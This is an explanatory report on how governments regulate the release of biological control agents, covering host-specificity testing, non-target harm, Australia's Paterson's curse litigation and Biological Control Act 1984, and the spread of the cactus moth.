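# Approval regimes for releasing biological control agents

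## What a release decision is, and why it needs permission

Biological control is the use of living organisms, called agents, to suppress pests and weeds, called targets. An agent may be an insect, a mite, a fungus or a virus. In classical biological control, scientists find a natural enemy in the region where the target evolved, bring it to a country where the target has become a problem, and release it to breed and spread without further help. Between the world wars, imported insects brought prickly pear cactus under control across some 25 million hectares of eastern Australia. However, nobody can eradicate an agent once it has established widely in a new country, as McFadyen points out in the review *Biological Control of Weeds* (1998). Several governments therefore require permission before a release.

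Growers also release natural enemies that they do not expect to last. In augmentative biological control, a company mass-rears the agent, a grower releases it to suppress a pest temporarily, and the grower buys more when the effect wears off. *Sustainable Use and Conservation of Microbial and Invertebrate Biological Control Agents* (Buitenhuis, Cock and colleagues, 2023) describes this as largely a commercial business, whereas governments usually lead classical programmes as a public good. The same species can be used in both ways. The weevil that controls salvinia, a floating fern, has established in Australia, and people there also tip bags of weevil-infested fern into ponds that the insect has not reached. The important question for permission is whether the population will persist, because a bad batch of greenhouse mites is a problem for only one season if the species cannot survive outdoors.

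### From foreign survey to established population

Yellow starthistle is a spiny Mediterranean plant that reached California more than 130 years ago, mostly in contaminated alfalfa seed, and now infests about 8 million hectares of the western United States and Canada. In its home region it grows sparsely, apparently under natural control, so the search for agents begins there. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) issues US release permits. Its assessment of one starthistle insect, *Field Release of Ceratapion basicorne* (2019), lists five steps: foreign exploration, host-specificity studies, approval, release and establishment, and monitoring.

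The search depends on knowing exactly what the weed is. Botanists had to work out which species of salvinia had invaded Australia, and so where it came from, before anyone could find the right weevil, as Cullen, Palmer and Sheppard recount in *Biological control of weeds in Australia*. For starthistle, one promising find was the weevil *Ceratapion basicorne*. The female lays eggs in the young leaves in spring, the larvae tunnel down to the top of the root and feed there, and the plant grows stunted, with fewer flowers and seeds.

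Staff keep a candidate like this in a sealed quarantine laboratory while they rear it, rid it of parasites and diseases, and test what else it eats. McFadyen put the average effort at three scientist-years for each agent tested and introduced, or about $460,000 in 1997 including support staff and facilities.

If the regulator grants a permit, the programme releases the agent, often into field cages at first, and later moves insects from thriving sites to new ones. An agent has established when its population sustains itself in the wild. According to McFadyen, usually 60 per cent of introduced agents establish and a third of those achieve control. Control can take another ten years. The Australian record is better. Cullen and colleagues count 288 species released, of which 196 established and 101 gave at least partial control. A regulator who approves a release is therefore allowing a permanent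 introduction with roughly a one-in-five to one-in-three chance of being useful.

### Testing what an agent will eat

An agent's host range is the set of species on which it can feed or develop. Host-specificity testing means offering the agent other species, in quarantine or in the field, to find out which it attacks. No laboratory can test every plant in a country, so the choice of test plants matters. The standard way to choose them is the centrifugal phylogenetic method, which the entomologist A. J. Wapshere set out in 1974. Testers start with the target's closest relatives, usually other species in the same genus, and work outwards through the wider family to more distant relatives. They do this because specialised insects recognise and accept their hosts by particular traits, which related plants tend to share. If the agent refuses every plant at one degree of relatedness, those at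 the next are unlikely to suit it either.

Wapshere also kept a list of "safeguard" plants unrelated to the weed. Later researchers argued that modern family trees made most of that list unnecessary, and the APHIS test list for the starthistle weevil came entirely from starthistle's own family, the daisies. *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019), a global review, found that about three-quarters of recorded field attacks on other plants were within the target weed's family, which fits the method's central prediction.

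Testers rely mainly on two kinds of test. In a no-choice test, the insect gets only one plant species, so it eats that plant or starves. Testers record whether adults feed and lay eggs and whether larvae reach adulthood. They run the same test on the target weed to check that the insects are healthy and to provide a baseline. The plants on which the insect can complete its life cycle make up its fundamental host range. In a choice test, the insect gets the target weed and other plants together, in a large cage or an open field. The plants it uses under natural conditions make up its realized host range. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, a 2014 study of American permits by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, cites many cases in which the two ranges were compared, and the realized range is always narrower.

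Which test is fairer depends on how the agent moves between plants. Landcare Research's *The Biological Control of Weeds Book* (2008), a New Zealand manual, treats no-choice tests as right for fungi, which disperse passively and cannot choose the plant they land on, and choice tests as right for insects that search for food. Results also depend on how testers define vulnerability. Arnett and Louda (2002) note that testers traditionally treat a plant as vulnerable if larvae can develop on it. By that measure, a plant that only adults feed on can look safe.

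### Why a cage can mislead

When laboratory tests are wrong, they mostly overstate how much an agent will attack plants other than its target. The South American beetle *Gratiana boliviana* was a candidate for controlling a weed called tropical soda apple. When quarantine staff offered it both plants, it laid an average of 68 eggs on the weed and 0.2 on eggplant. In separate tests in Argentina, a few larvae grew to adulthood on eggplant. These results might have ruled the beetle out, but researchers then searched 30 unsprayed eggplant fields in its native range and found no sign of it. In an open-field trial, it ignored eggplant. The beetle was released in Florida in 2003. By 2014 it lived throughout the state, and Hinz and colleagues knew of no damage to the eggplant crop.

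A cage removes much of what keeps an insect off a plant in the wild. Outdoors, the insect has to find the plant by sight or smell, both have to be active in the same season and habitat, and the insect's preferred food is usually close by. Paynter reports in *To release or not to release?* that the native New Zealand plant *Senecio wairauensis* supports one agent in starvation tests, but no evidence of attack in the field has been found since the agent's release in 1983.

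Tests can also understate what an insect will eat. McFadyen says a refusal to feed is conclusive only if the insects come from the population that the programme will release, are healthy and ready to feed, and get plants in suitable condition. Season alone can reverse a result. Before two leaf beetles were released against purple loosestrife, a wetland weed, researchers ran two open-field tests in Europe with two related American plants. Beetles that had just come through the winter did not attack either American plant. Newly emerged adults of the next generation stripped the loosestrife and ate an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the leaf surface of the American plants.

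The size of an agent's population in the field also matters, and cage tests cannot reproduce it. In India, starving *Zygogramma* beetles had eaten sunflower in tests, but the scientists did not foresee how large the beetle population would be in its first years. The beetles attacked sunflower crops, though the damage was minor and subsided as the target weed declined. In their global review, Hinz and colleagues add that pollen from the weed drifted onto the sunflowers and stimulated the beetles to feed, an effect nobody had tested for.

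A well-run no-choice test is close to a worst case. In 2014 Hinz and colleagues knew of no agent that had attacked a plant outside its fundamental host range, and they criticised relying on such tests alone as needlessly safe. But this assurance covers only the plants tested. And when tests show that an agent will attack something people value, the results cannot settle whether to release it, a decision McFadyen calls "ultimately political".

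### Direct and indirect harm

A non-target effect is harm to anything other than the target. It is direct when the agent itself attacks, and Hinz and colleagues sort direct attacks by how long they last. Collateral damage happens when a swarm of agents has destroyed the target and feeds on unrelated plants nearby for a few days or weeks. Spillover attack affects relatives of the target, on which the agent may breed, but it fades if the target disappears. Sustained attack persists because the agent can live on the other plant indefinitely. It is the kind most likely to reduce a whole population.

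In *Risk and ethics in biological control* (2005), Delfosse distinguishes hazard, the agent's innate capacity to do harm, from exposure, whether the agent and the plant meet. How much an attack matters depends on both. In quarantine, the loosestrife beetles fed and laid eggs on crepe myrtle, a popular garden shrub, so California at first refused them. Researchers in Oregon then set out crepe myrtle at increasing distances from a loosestrife stand full of beetles. Heavy defoliation stopped within 30 metres, and at about 50 metres there was almost none. The beetles could harm crepe myrtle, but exposure was small, and California allowed releases in the north of the state.

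Biological control can indirectly harm species that depend on the target. Black cockatoos in the Western Australian wheat belt now live on the seeds of an introduced weed, *Emex australis*, and concern for them delayed the release of agents against it. In the United States, endangered birds nest in saltcedar, an invasive tree. Host-specificity tests cannot detect this kind of harm because they record only what the agent eats. McFadyen thinks the worry is overdone because control usually takes ten years or more and never eradicates the weed, so native vegetation has time to grow back. That is reassuring only where native vegetation does grow back, which will vary from place to place.

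### Why private choice fails

Suppose there were no permits. A rancher with a starthistle problem could import weevils, release them and judge the result by his own pasture. The economist Clement Tisdell identified what is wrong with this arrangement. The effects spill over onto other people, so the person who releases the agent neither bears all of the harm nor gains all of the benefit. (Spillovers in this economic sense are separate from the spillover attack that biologists describe.)

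If the weevil attacks safflower, an oilseed crop, safflower growers bear the loss, and the rancher has little reason to pay for tests that would protect them. Without intervention, people will therefore release too many risky agents. They will also develop too few good ones, because every rancher in the region gets a harmless, effective weevil free, and no single rancher will spend half a million dollars to find and test it. A permit addresses only the first problem, so public money has to address the second. That money has often been well spent. Cullen and colleagues report an average benefit of 23 dollars for each dollar put into Australian weed programmes.

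Neighbours cannot easily settle a disagreement over a release by bargaining, because a flying insect cannot be confined to the land of owners who want it. McFadyen suggests compensation where the target has only minor economic value to somebody, as with strawberry guava in Hawaii, but that requires knowing who would lose, and some of those people may live abroad. Of the 457 weed agents in the global review by Hinz and colleagues, 67 spread to other countries naturally or by accident. Benefits cross borders too. Sri Lanka's salvinia programme returned 1,675 times its cost, largely because Australia had already tested and used the weevil.

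### How officials decided before special laws

For most of the history of biological control, a small circle of officials and entomologists decided whether to release an agent. The first release of an agent against a weed, in 1795, was a mistake, because people confused a cochineal insect with the related species that yields red dye. From the 1860s, others deliberately spread the insect through India and Sri Lanka to kill cactus. Until 1960, programmes either did no host testing or checked only that the agent would not attack crops. Between 1902 and 1960, they released five agents with broad diets against the shrub lantana after little or no testing. For some lantana insects, scientists in Australia and Africa relied on how the insect had behaved in Hawaii.

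In Australia, at least, practice became stricter before the law did. Scientists began to consider native plants in the 1970s, when they proposed importing a rust fungus to control skeleton weed, but the country's wildlife protection law dates only from 1982. Skeleton weed had some grazing value in a few regions, and representatives of the regions and interests involved settled the conflict over controlling it through discussion. Weeds Australia's *What is weed biocontrol?* lists 25 target weeds whose programmes predate the formal approval process that began in 1983.

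Where officials did apply a law, it had usually been written for another purpose. The United States and Canada regulated weed agents under statutes meant to keep out insects that damage plants, so the agents became, in McFadyen's phrase, "beneficial pests". In some countries, no authority had clear power to approve a release. Informal consultation could work well when officials knew everyone with a stake and those people could agree, but it offered little to anyone the officials had not thought to ask.

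### Four questions and two errors

Formal regimes differ mainly in how they answer four questions. One is who carries the burden of proof, meaning who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The evidence usually is inconclusive to some degree, because no test can guarantee that an agent will never attack another species. When there is doubt, the agent stays in quarantine if the applicant carries the burden and is released if the objector does. The standard of proof matters as much. The Australian Conservation Foundation once argued that nobody should introduce a new agent until all its potential effects were known. McFadyen replied that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to meet that standard, so requiring it would end classical biological control.

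Another question is who may object to a release, and whether an objection can stop it or is only recorded. McFadyen, herself a biological control scientist, wanted scientists to supply information and public bodies to make the final decision after an open process. An open process may still attract little public comment. APHIS received only one comment on the starthistle weevil during a 30-day comment period in 2009.

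Regulators also have to weigh harm that nobody can reverse. Delfosse applies the economic concept of quasi-option value, which is the value of the information that might be gained by delaying an irreversible step. As a hypothetical example, suppose a release brings benefits worth 30 if the agent is safe and a permanent loss of 100 if it is not, and the chance of harm is one in five. Releasing now looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. But suppose a further trial would settle whether the agent is safe, and each year of waiting forgoes benefits worth 3. If the trial takes one year and the regulator then releases the agent only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.8 × 27 = 21.6. Waiting remains the better choice unless the trial takes more than a little over eight years, at which point the lost benefits outweigh the value of the information. If the agent could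 be recalled, there would be much less reason to wait.

An agent cannot be recalled after release, but a regulator can still require monitoring, forbid people to carry the agent to new areas, or use what went wrong to judge the next application. All of these depend on someone checking what the agent has done. McFadyen found that there had been little follow-up even on whether agents reduced the target weed, chiefly because sponsors thought it unnecessary.

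An approval regime can err by approving a harmful agent or by refusing or delaying a good one. A stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common, and only better evidence reduces both. People also notice the first error more easily, because a harmful agent leaves damaged plants and angry growers. If a good agent stays in quarantine, the weed remains, but few people will blame the regulator.

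Hinz and colleagues tried to illustrate the second error with five successful American programmes whose agents, they believe, regulators would refuse today. One agent, a leaf beetle, helped cut St John's wort in California from more than 800,000 hectares to under 1 per cent of that area. The beetle also attacks a native relative of the weed, but the native plant has remained common. Hinz and colleagues work in biological control and have an interest in easier permits. They base their forecast of APHIS's decisions largely on how it treated one insect, the starthistle weevil.

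That case is still awkward for the agency. A committee of experts from federal agencies and other bodies recommended the weevil, but APHIS refused it because it might harm safflower, probably because of results from no-choice tests. In five open-field experiments the weevil never attacked safflower, and nobody had reported it on that crop in the regions of Europe and Asia where both occur. The final assessment appeared in August 2019, ten years after the call for comments, and APHIS announced a finding of no significant impact the following month in its *Notice of Availability of an Environmental Assessment* (2019). Releases began in 2020. Moran (2022), summarising the tests for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that the weevil damaged 8 of 53 plant species in the laboratory and only starthistle in the field. How much harm the ten-year delay did depends on how well the weevil turns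 out to suppress starthistle.

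## Australia: the Paterson's curse lawsuit and the Biological Control Act 1984

Discussion had settled the conflict over skeleton weed, but it failed to settle the one over Paterson's curse, a pasture weed. In 1980 four people who wanted to keep the plant went to court and stopped the programme against it, although no judge decided whether the programme was worthwhile. Parliament responded with the Biological Control Act 1984, which lets a minister weigh a release's gains and losses across the whole country and, if the release passes this test, protect the people who carry it out from lawsuits.

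### A plant with two names

Paterson's curse (*Echium plantagineum*) is a purple-flowered annual from the Mediterranean and western Europe. Kemp (1984), in *Problems Associated With Paterson's Curse*, traces the name to a Mr Paterson, who grew it as a garden flower near Albury, New South Wales, in about 1880. In about 1897 the plant spread through a fence onto a reserve for travelling livestock, and the animals carried its seeds across the district. By 1985 it grew on more than 30 million hectares. People who valued it called it Salvation Jane.

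Most graziers had reason to hate Paterson's curse. The plant contains pyrrolizidine alkaloids, which damage the liver. A damaged liver stores too much copper, and stress can release that copper into the blood, where it destroys red blood cells. Sheep therefore often died a few days after being yarded or shorn. Kemp, a veterinary inspector, describes a farm where 15 ewes from a mob of 350 died in January 1982 and another 55 died in the spring and summer of 1983. The weed also smothered clover in districts with more than about 400 mm of rain a year, and one farmer estimated that his worst paddocks carried a quarter of the stock that good pasture would.

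The severity of poisoning varied widely between flocks. In one trial, 23 crossbred ewes spent eight months on a paddock mostly covered in Paterson's curse. None died, but several had progressive liver damage, and their average weight gain differed by 8 kg from that of ewes on clean pasture. In another trial, researchers fed ten Merino wethers a diet that was 80 per cent Paterson's curse, and only one developed mild liver damage of the typical kind. A grazier with Merinos could reasonably worry less about the weed than a neighbour with crossbred ewes.

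In drier country, with 300 to 350 mm of rain, the plant stayed green after other pasture had dried off, so some graziers relied on it. Landcare Research's *Conflicts of interest* uses the plant as an example of a weed that divided a single industry. Beekeepers valued it more consistently. It gave them large amounts of light honey to export or blend with darker honey, and its early pollen built up their hives before the main honey flows and the season for pollinating crops. But on one farm that grew lucerne for seed, the bees preferred the weed's flowers to the crop's.

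### The lawsuit

The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national research agency, began looking for natural enemies of Paterson's curse in 1972. Scientists chose eight candidates from a hundred or more insect species and had brought the first into quarantine by 1979, according to *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Biological Control of Echium Weed Species* (Nordblom, Smyth and colleagues, 2001). In 1980 CSIRO released a leaf-mining moth at three sites in New South Wales to see whether it would survive. At about the same time, two landholders and two beekeepers sued in the High Court, Australia's highest court.

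The plaintiffs relied on private nuisance, a common-law claim that a landholder can bring when someone unlawfully interferes with the use or enjoyment of their land. The court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that holds until the case is decided. CSIRO's planned spring releases did not go ahead, and the surviving insects from the test releases were destroyed. They could be destroyed only because the moth had barely arrived, and an injunction granted after it had established would have come too late to help the beekeepers.

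Accounts disagree about which court granted the injunction and when. Nordblom and colleagues place it in the Supreme Court of South Australia in 1980. A state minister dated it to June 1983 in the Parliament of South Australia's *Biological Control (Miscellaneous) Amendment Bill*. Whalan and Kaney's *Biotechnology and the Law*, a 1986 article in the *Federal Law Review*, gives the clearest sequence. The case began as High Court action No 9 of 1980, in which Justice Stephen granted the interim injunction. It then moved to the Supreme Court of South Australia, where the parties agreed to end the proceedings. CSIRO promised to halt the programme but kept the right to ask the court to lift or change the injunction. The 1983 date may belong to this later stage.

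Spending on the programme followed the same pattern. Nordblom and colleagues record that CSIRO and the states contributed about $259,000 in 1981, $48,000 in 1982 and nothing from 1983 to 1986.

The settlement left open whether releasing an insect could be a nuisance, because no court had ruled on the question after a full trial. But according to Cullen and colleagues, one landowner could halt a national programme by proving unlawful interference with his land. Nobody could keep the insects off just that farm, so protecting one landowner meant stopping the release for everybody.

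Nuisance law also gave the court little room to consider what other people would gain. Whalan and Kaney cite estimates that beekeepers and dry-country graziers stood to lose about $1.8 million a year, while the rest of agriculture might eventually gain up to $35 million a year if the weed were eradicated. The second figure is generous because biological control does not eradicate weeds, but the gap was still wide. Whalan and Kaney also worried that farmers tired of waiting would release agents themselves. Somebody in Gippsland, Victoria, had already released a rust fungus against blackberry.

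### Two declarations, with a public hearing if the minister wants one

Federal and state agriculture ministers jointly worked out a response, which the Commonwealth Parliament passed in October 1984. The *Biological Control Act 1984*, in its original text (Federal Register of Legislation, 1984), divides the decision in two. The minister first declares the pest a target organism and then declares its natural enemy an agent organism, although the two processes can overlap. A beekeeper who wants to keep the weed has to defeat the target declaration, while a farmer who fears that the insect will eat his crop has to defeat the agent declaration.

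Anyone can apply for either declaration. Under the original Act, the minister serving as the Commonwealth Biological Control Authority passed the application to the Australian Agricultural Council, a body of agriculture ministers. The application went further only if the Council recommended it. The Authority then published a notice giving supporters and objectors six weeks to write in. A notice about a target had to appear in at least one newspaper in every state and describe any benefits of leaving the organism alone. A notice about an agent had to appear only in the government's official gazette, which few beekeepers or farmers are likely to read.

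The Authority had to consider the submissions. If there was evidence that the proposal would harm a person or the environment, and nobody had investigated the matter adequately, the Authority could order an inquiry. A commission of inquiry would normally sit in public, take evidence on oath and assess the benefits and disadvantages "from the broad community viewpoint". The Authority then had to consider the commission's report but did not have to follow it.

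An objector could make a submission but had no right to an inquiry and no veto. The Act allowed an appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, if the Authority refused to hold an inquiry or made a decision that conflicted with an inquiry's findings. It allowed no appeal if the Council refused to recommend an application, so an application could fail at that stage without a hearing.

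### How the Act compares harms

Under section 20, an organism qualifies as a target only if the Authority is satisfied that it is causing harm and that biological control will probably work. The Authority must also be satisfied either that controlling the organism throughout Australia would cause no significant harm to any person or to the environment, or that the harm would be "significantly less" than the harm from failing to control it. Beekeepers would clearly lose money if Paterson's curse were controlled, so it could hardly have met the first of these alternatives and had to meet the second.

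Section 29 sets a similar test for an agent, with two differences. First, it excludes any harm caused by the target's decline, so a beekeeper whose objection to targeting the weed failed cannot raise the same loss against the insect. Second, if the target can be controlled in some other way, an agent that would do significant harm must do significantly less harm than that other method.

Suppose a weed does $20 million of harm a year and an agent would do $2 million of harm to other plants. The agent easily passes when compared with doing nothing. It also passes when compared with a herbicide that could control the weed nationally but would do $10 million of harm, though it fails if the herbicide would do only $1 million. The section compares harms and does not mention expense, so it is unclear how the Authority should treat an alternative that is very safe but very expensive.

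The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the release, because the Authority must be satisfied on every point before it makes a declaration. The standard is much lower than certainty, since a target need only be likely to respond to biological control and an agent need only be capable of controlling it. Neither section quantifies "significantly less" or gives permanent harm extra weight. A decision-maker who thinks irreversibility matters has to weigh it in the general comparison.

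Both tests also add up harm across the country. A court hearing a nuisance claim would have focused on the four plaintiffs and largely ignored the graziers who stood to gain. Under the Act, the graziers' gains can outweigh the plaintiffs' losses even if those losses put the plaintiffs out of business.

Section 30 provides a faster route for emergencies, such as a pest that seriously threatens human health or is likely to do significant damage to the economy. The Authority can declare a target and an agent without public notice or an inquiry, but it must be satisfied that the release would have no significant adverse effects. It cannot offset such effects against larger benefits. This stricter test is sensible because nobody has had a chance to object, but officials in an emergency will also have had less time to look for adverse effects. An objector could appeal to the tribunal, but an appeal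 would be of little use if the insects had already been released.

### The liability bar

Under section 36, once the Authority has declared an agent, nobody can sue to prevent a release that follows the declaration's conditions, or sue for damages afterwards. The section also covers court orders that were already in force when the agent was declared, such as the one against CSIRO.

There is one exception, which applies only to damages and only if three conditions hold together. Suppose a beetle released against a weed destroys a nursery's ornamental shrubs. The nursery can sue if:

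- its loss came from a significant effect of the release on other organisms;
- Australian experts on the beetle knew, or had reasonable grounds to expect, that the release could have such an effect; and
- the Authority did not take that possibility into account.

The nursery gets nothing if the Authority considered the risk to shrubs and approved the beetle anyway, or if no expert could have expected the damage. Whalan and Kaney concluded that liability would be unlikely whenever the Authority had considered the risk.

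The exception gives an applicant a good reason to report every risk that experts already know about, because a risk the Authority has considered can no longer lead to damages. It gives much less reason to look for new risks. Because the exception does not extend to injunctions, a farmer who finds strong new evidence of harm cannot ask a court to stop further releases and must instead persuade the Authority to revoke the declaration.

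Parliament could have chosen a milder rule that barred injunctions but allowed damages. The programme would have gone ahead, and the people it hurt could have claimed their losses. In the Parliament of South Australia, the minister explained the stronger rule by saying that programmes in the public interest should proceed without interruption by litigation. This is a good argument against injunctions, since one landholder could otherwise block a release that thousands of others wanted. It is weaker against damages because a claim for damages does not stop a release, although the prospect of many claims might make an agency unwilling to attempt a release. Allowing damages would also have left CSIRO to pay for all the losses while graziers kept the gains, unless the government had found a way to charge them.

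Section 53 allows the Authority to revoke a declaration, but this only ends permission for future releases under the Act. The Authority can attach conditions to a declaration, such as limits on who may release the agent and in what circumstances. However, the Act does not require anyone to monitor the agent after release, so the evidence that would justify revocation may never be collected.

### From one territory to the whole country

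Because the Commonwealth Parliament has limited constitutional powers, the Act covered only the Australian Capital Territory, the small area around Canberra, and any external territories that the minister added. An insect released in Canberra would soon reach New South Wales, where a farmer could still sue under the common law. Whalan and Kaney thought the Act would probably be "impotent" without matching state laws. When they wrote, only New South Wales had made much progress towards one, and they had heard that people with interests at stake were lobbying against the bills elsewhere. The other states followed over several years. South Australia's version dates from 1986.

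The cooperative scheme gives each member of the ministers' council a veto. Amendments in December 1986 required the council to be unanimous, and the current text, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Biological Control Act 1984* (2024), still requires this. The council must agree unanimously before the Authority gives public notice of a proposed target and again before the Authority declares it. The same applies to the agent, so a full programme needs at least four unanimous recommendations. The Authority also needs the council's unanimous agreement to order an inquiry or revoke a declaration.

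A single state can therefore protect a plant that its farmers value, or keep an agent's declaration in force after every other government has changed its mind. New Zealand may also have a veto, because the current definition of the council describes a body that includes the country's agriculture minister.

### The 1985 inquiry and its two ratios

Paterson's curse was the first test of the new procedure. The Industries Assistance Commission, a federal body that advised on support for industry, held the inquiry and published its final report in September 1985. It estimated the total benefits of biological control at about $155 million and the costs at $14.8 million, which is a ratio of 10.5 to 1. The costs were $10.4 million in losses to beekeeping, $1.4 million in lost crop pollination and $3.0 million for research and implementation.

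Tisdell later calculated a benefit-cost ratio of almost 48 to 1 for the same programme. He counted only the programme's own spending as a cost and subtracted the losses to beekeeping and pollination from the benefits. The calculation, in millions of dollars, is as follows.

| | Inquiry | Tisdell |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 155 | 155 − 11.8 = 143.2 |
| Costs | 11.8 + 3.0 = 14.8 | 3.0 |
| Benefits divided by costs | 10.5 | 47.7 |
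| Benefits minus costs | 140.2 | 140.2 |

The net gain to Australia is the same in both calculations. Tisdell's ratio is useful to a research agency with a fixed budget because it shows the national gain from each dollar the agency spends. The inquiry's ratio compares the gains with everything anyone gives up, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know.

Tisdell's method can make a very divisive programme look excellent. If the losses to other people had been $100 million instead of $11.8 million, his ratio would still have been about 18 to 1, while the inquiry's would have fallen to 1.5 to 1. Neither ratio shows who loses. For example, the inquiry's total cost would have been the same if beekeepers had lost nothing and the research had cost $14.8 million.

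The list of costs omits some of the people who would lose from the weed's removal. Nordblom and colleagues, who reused the inquiry's figures for each district, report that the inquiry expected removal to change stocking rates by anything from a 20 per cent increase to a 10 per cent decrease. The decreases were presumably in the dry country where graziers depended on the plant. If so, the inquiry had already subtracted those graziers' losses from other graziers' gains before it arrived at $155 million.

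Section 20 compares the harm from control with the harm from failing to control, which neither ratio quite does. On the inquiry's figures, these harms were $11.8 million and about $155 million, a ratio of roughly 1 to 13. By any ordinary reading, the harm from control was significantly less. The Authority declared both the weed and its agents in 1985.

The delay was also costly. Spending on the programme did not recover until 1987, about seven years after the injunction. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a seven-year delay reduces the present value of a $143 million gain by about $41 million. This is a rough figure, but it is more than three times the losses that the lawsuit was meant to prevent. Some of the delay would have been justified if it had produced better evidence about the insects, but most of it was spent creating a new legal procedure.

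### What happened to the weed and the beekeepers

By 2001 scientists and state agencies had made about 1,000 releases of the crown weevil *Mogulones larvatus* and had confirmed that 400 of them succeeded. Nordblom and colleagues used field data to estimate that the weevil would spread 0.8 to 1.7 km a year, and to estimate how much of the Paterson's curse it would attack. They valued the extra grazing at $8 a year for each additional sheep the land could carry. At a 5 per cent discount rate, they projected a ratio of benefits to costs of 14 to 1 by 2015 and 47 to 1 by 2050.

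The second number is close to Tisdell's 48 to 1 only by coincidence, because Nordblom and colleagues used different prices, a longer period and observed rates of spread. They also left out the beekeepers, whose losses Tisdell had deducted from the benefits. Including them would not have changed the result much. Even if inflation had doubled it, the old estimate of $1.8 million a year for beekeepers and dry-country graziers would be about 5 per cent of the $73 million benefit projected for 2015.

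The projection is more sensitive to timing. Benefits were close to zero in 2000, and Nordblom and colleagues expected them to arrive more slowly than the 1985 inquiry had. Raising the discount rate from 5 to 11 per cent reduces the ratio for 2050 from 47 to 9. The researchers also expected the weevil to remove up to 90 per cent of the economic loss where autumn rain comes early, but no more than 32 per cent where it comes late, as in much of Western Australia, because the insect's life cycle there is poorly synchronised with the growth of the young plants.

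The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions (2016) later reported that surveys in northern Victoria suggest falls of 80 to 90 per cent in the weed's density and biomass, with similar results in South Australia and Western Australia. Three of the seven agents released provided most of the control. The decline alone does not prove that insects caused it, but Nordblom and colleagues had already found the crown weevil limiting the weed at two of its earliest release sites. The Centre's economic figures are also higher than the 2001 projection, at $1.2 billion in net benefits by 2050 from $23.1 million of research and development.

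It is unclear whether any beekeeper received compensation. Cullen and colleagues mention no payment in their account of the dispute. The Act allows an inquiry to consider whether people who lose from a declaration should get assistance, if the ministers' council approves the question. Whalan and Kaney report that the presiding commissioner preferred to postpone the question until the programme had started, because nobody knew whether the losses would be large enough to justify help. They also found that the government had given little thought to how assistance would work or who would fund it.

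Waiting for the losses to occur was a reasonable way to measure them, but it was bad for the beekeepers, who lost their right to sue before the losses could be measured. The inquiry estimated that losses to beekeeping and pollination would be less than 8 per cent of the benefits, so a small levy on the graziers who gained could have paid for compensation.

### Why most programmes avoid the Act

The Act has rarely been used since. Cullen and colleagues name only one other weed it was used for, blackberry, and blame the low use on the complicated process and the high cost of a public inquiry. Scientists had warned in 1984 that CSIRO would have to pay for advertising and legal representation. No court has tested the Act, so nobody knows how a judge would apply the exception to the liability bar.

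Programmes do not have to use the Act. Under section 52, a release that would otherwise be lawful remains lawful without a declaration. The Act offers legal protection to those who ask for it. Every importer, with or without a declaration, needs permission under other laws, currently the Biosecurity Act 2015 and the part of the Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999 that controls the international movement of wildlife.

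Before they apply to release an agent, researchers nominate the weed as a target. They consult people who might have a stake in it, assess how serious any conflict is and submit the nomination to a subcommittee of the National Biosecurity Committee. The subcommittee's support has no legal force, but it is usually enough if the conflict is minor. If the conflict is serious, the researchers may drop the nomination or use the Biological Control Act. The ordinary route averages about two years, compared with five to ten in the United States.

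A programme that takes the ordinary route has no statutory protection from lawsuits, so in principle it is as exposed to a nuisance claim as CSIRO was in 1980. In practice, it is safer because researchers have already looked for people who might object. An objector may also see less point in suing if the programme can respond by seeking a declaration. However, a harmful weed with a few determined defenders may never be nominated, in which case nobody holds an inquiry or calculates what the country has lost by leaving it alone.

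### Viruses, rabbits and carp

The Act has been more useful for vertebrate pests. Cullen and colleagues say it is generally recommended for all programmes against them, and officials used it for the release of rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus. This raised a legal problem because the original Act allowed the Authority to declare only "live organisms" as agents, and biologists disagree about whether a virus is alive. In *Second Reading*, a 2016 speech to the federal parliament, Pitt said that most scientists did not regard viruses as organisms, because they cannot reproduce without a host.

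If a court had ruled that the Act did not cover viruses, the declaration of a virus might have been invalid, and the people who released it might have lost their protection from lawsuits. Parliament therefore amended the Act to cover viruses and subviral agents by name, with effect from January 2017. The states amended their own laws to match, and the tests for harm stayed the same.

The change also matters for a proposal to release a herpesvirus against common carp, an introduced fish that dominates many rivers in south-eastern Australia. The National Carp Control Plan, published in 2022, left the decision to governments and called for more research first. No government had authorised a release by then.

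Carp would be a harder case for the Act than Paterson's curse. Large numbers of fish killed by the virus could foul the water and harm native species. If that counts as harm from controlling the target, section 29 excludes it from the decision about the virus, and the Authority would have to weigh it when declaring carp a target. But the amount of harm depends on how quickly the virus kills. Separating the decisions on target and agent therefore works less well here than for a weed that declines over ten years, because the main danger comes from the way the agent kills.

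## The cactus moth that crossed borders, and the international standard

An Australian minister can weigh graziers' gains against beekeepers' losses because the same Parliament governs both groups, but nobody has that power when an agent spreads from one country to another. The best-known example is the cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, which Australia used very successfully from the 1920s. Several Caribbean islands released it from 1957, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where its presence threatened Mexico. Governments have since agreed on an international standard for releases, but it gives a neighbouring country no power to stop one.

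### Prickly pear in Australia

Prickly pears are flat-padded cacti from the Americas. By 1925 they had infested 25 million hectares in Australia, and at least half of that land was useless. That year, scientists collected cactus moth larvae in Argentina. The adults laid about 3,000 eggs, which travelled to Australia via Cape Town on a ten-week voyage. Over the next nine years, the programme bred the moth and distributed about 2.75 billion eggs, according to Zimmermann, Moran and Hoffmann in *The Renowned Cactus Moth, Cactoblastis cactorum*.

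The female cactus moth stacks 60 to 100 eggs into a stick that looks like a cactus spine. The larvae bore into a pad together through a single hole and eat it from the inside, and bacteria and fungi then rot what is left. In August 1930, prickly pear was growing vigorously along 240 km of the Moonie River. Two years later, 90 per cent of it had collapsed. The moths then ran short of food and the cactus grew back in 1933, but the moths recovered and the cactus declined again. After comparing Australia with South Africa, Hoffmann and others recently attributed more of the control to a cochineal insect. Cullen and colleagues still regard the moth as the more important agent in most areas.

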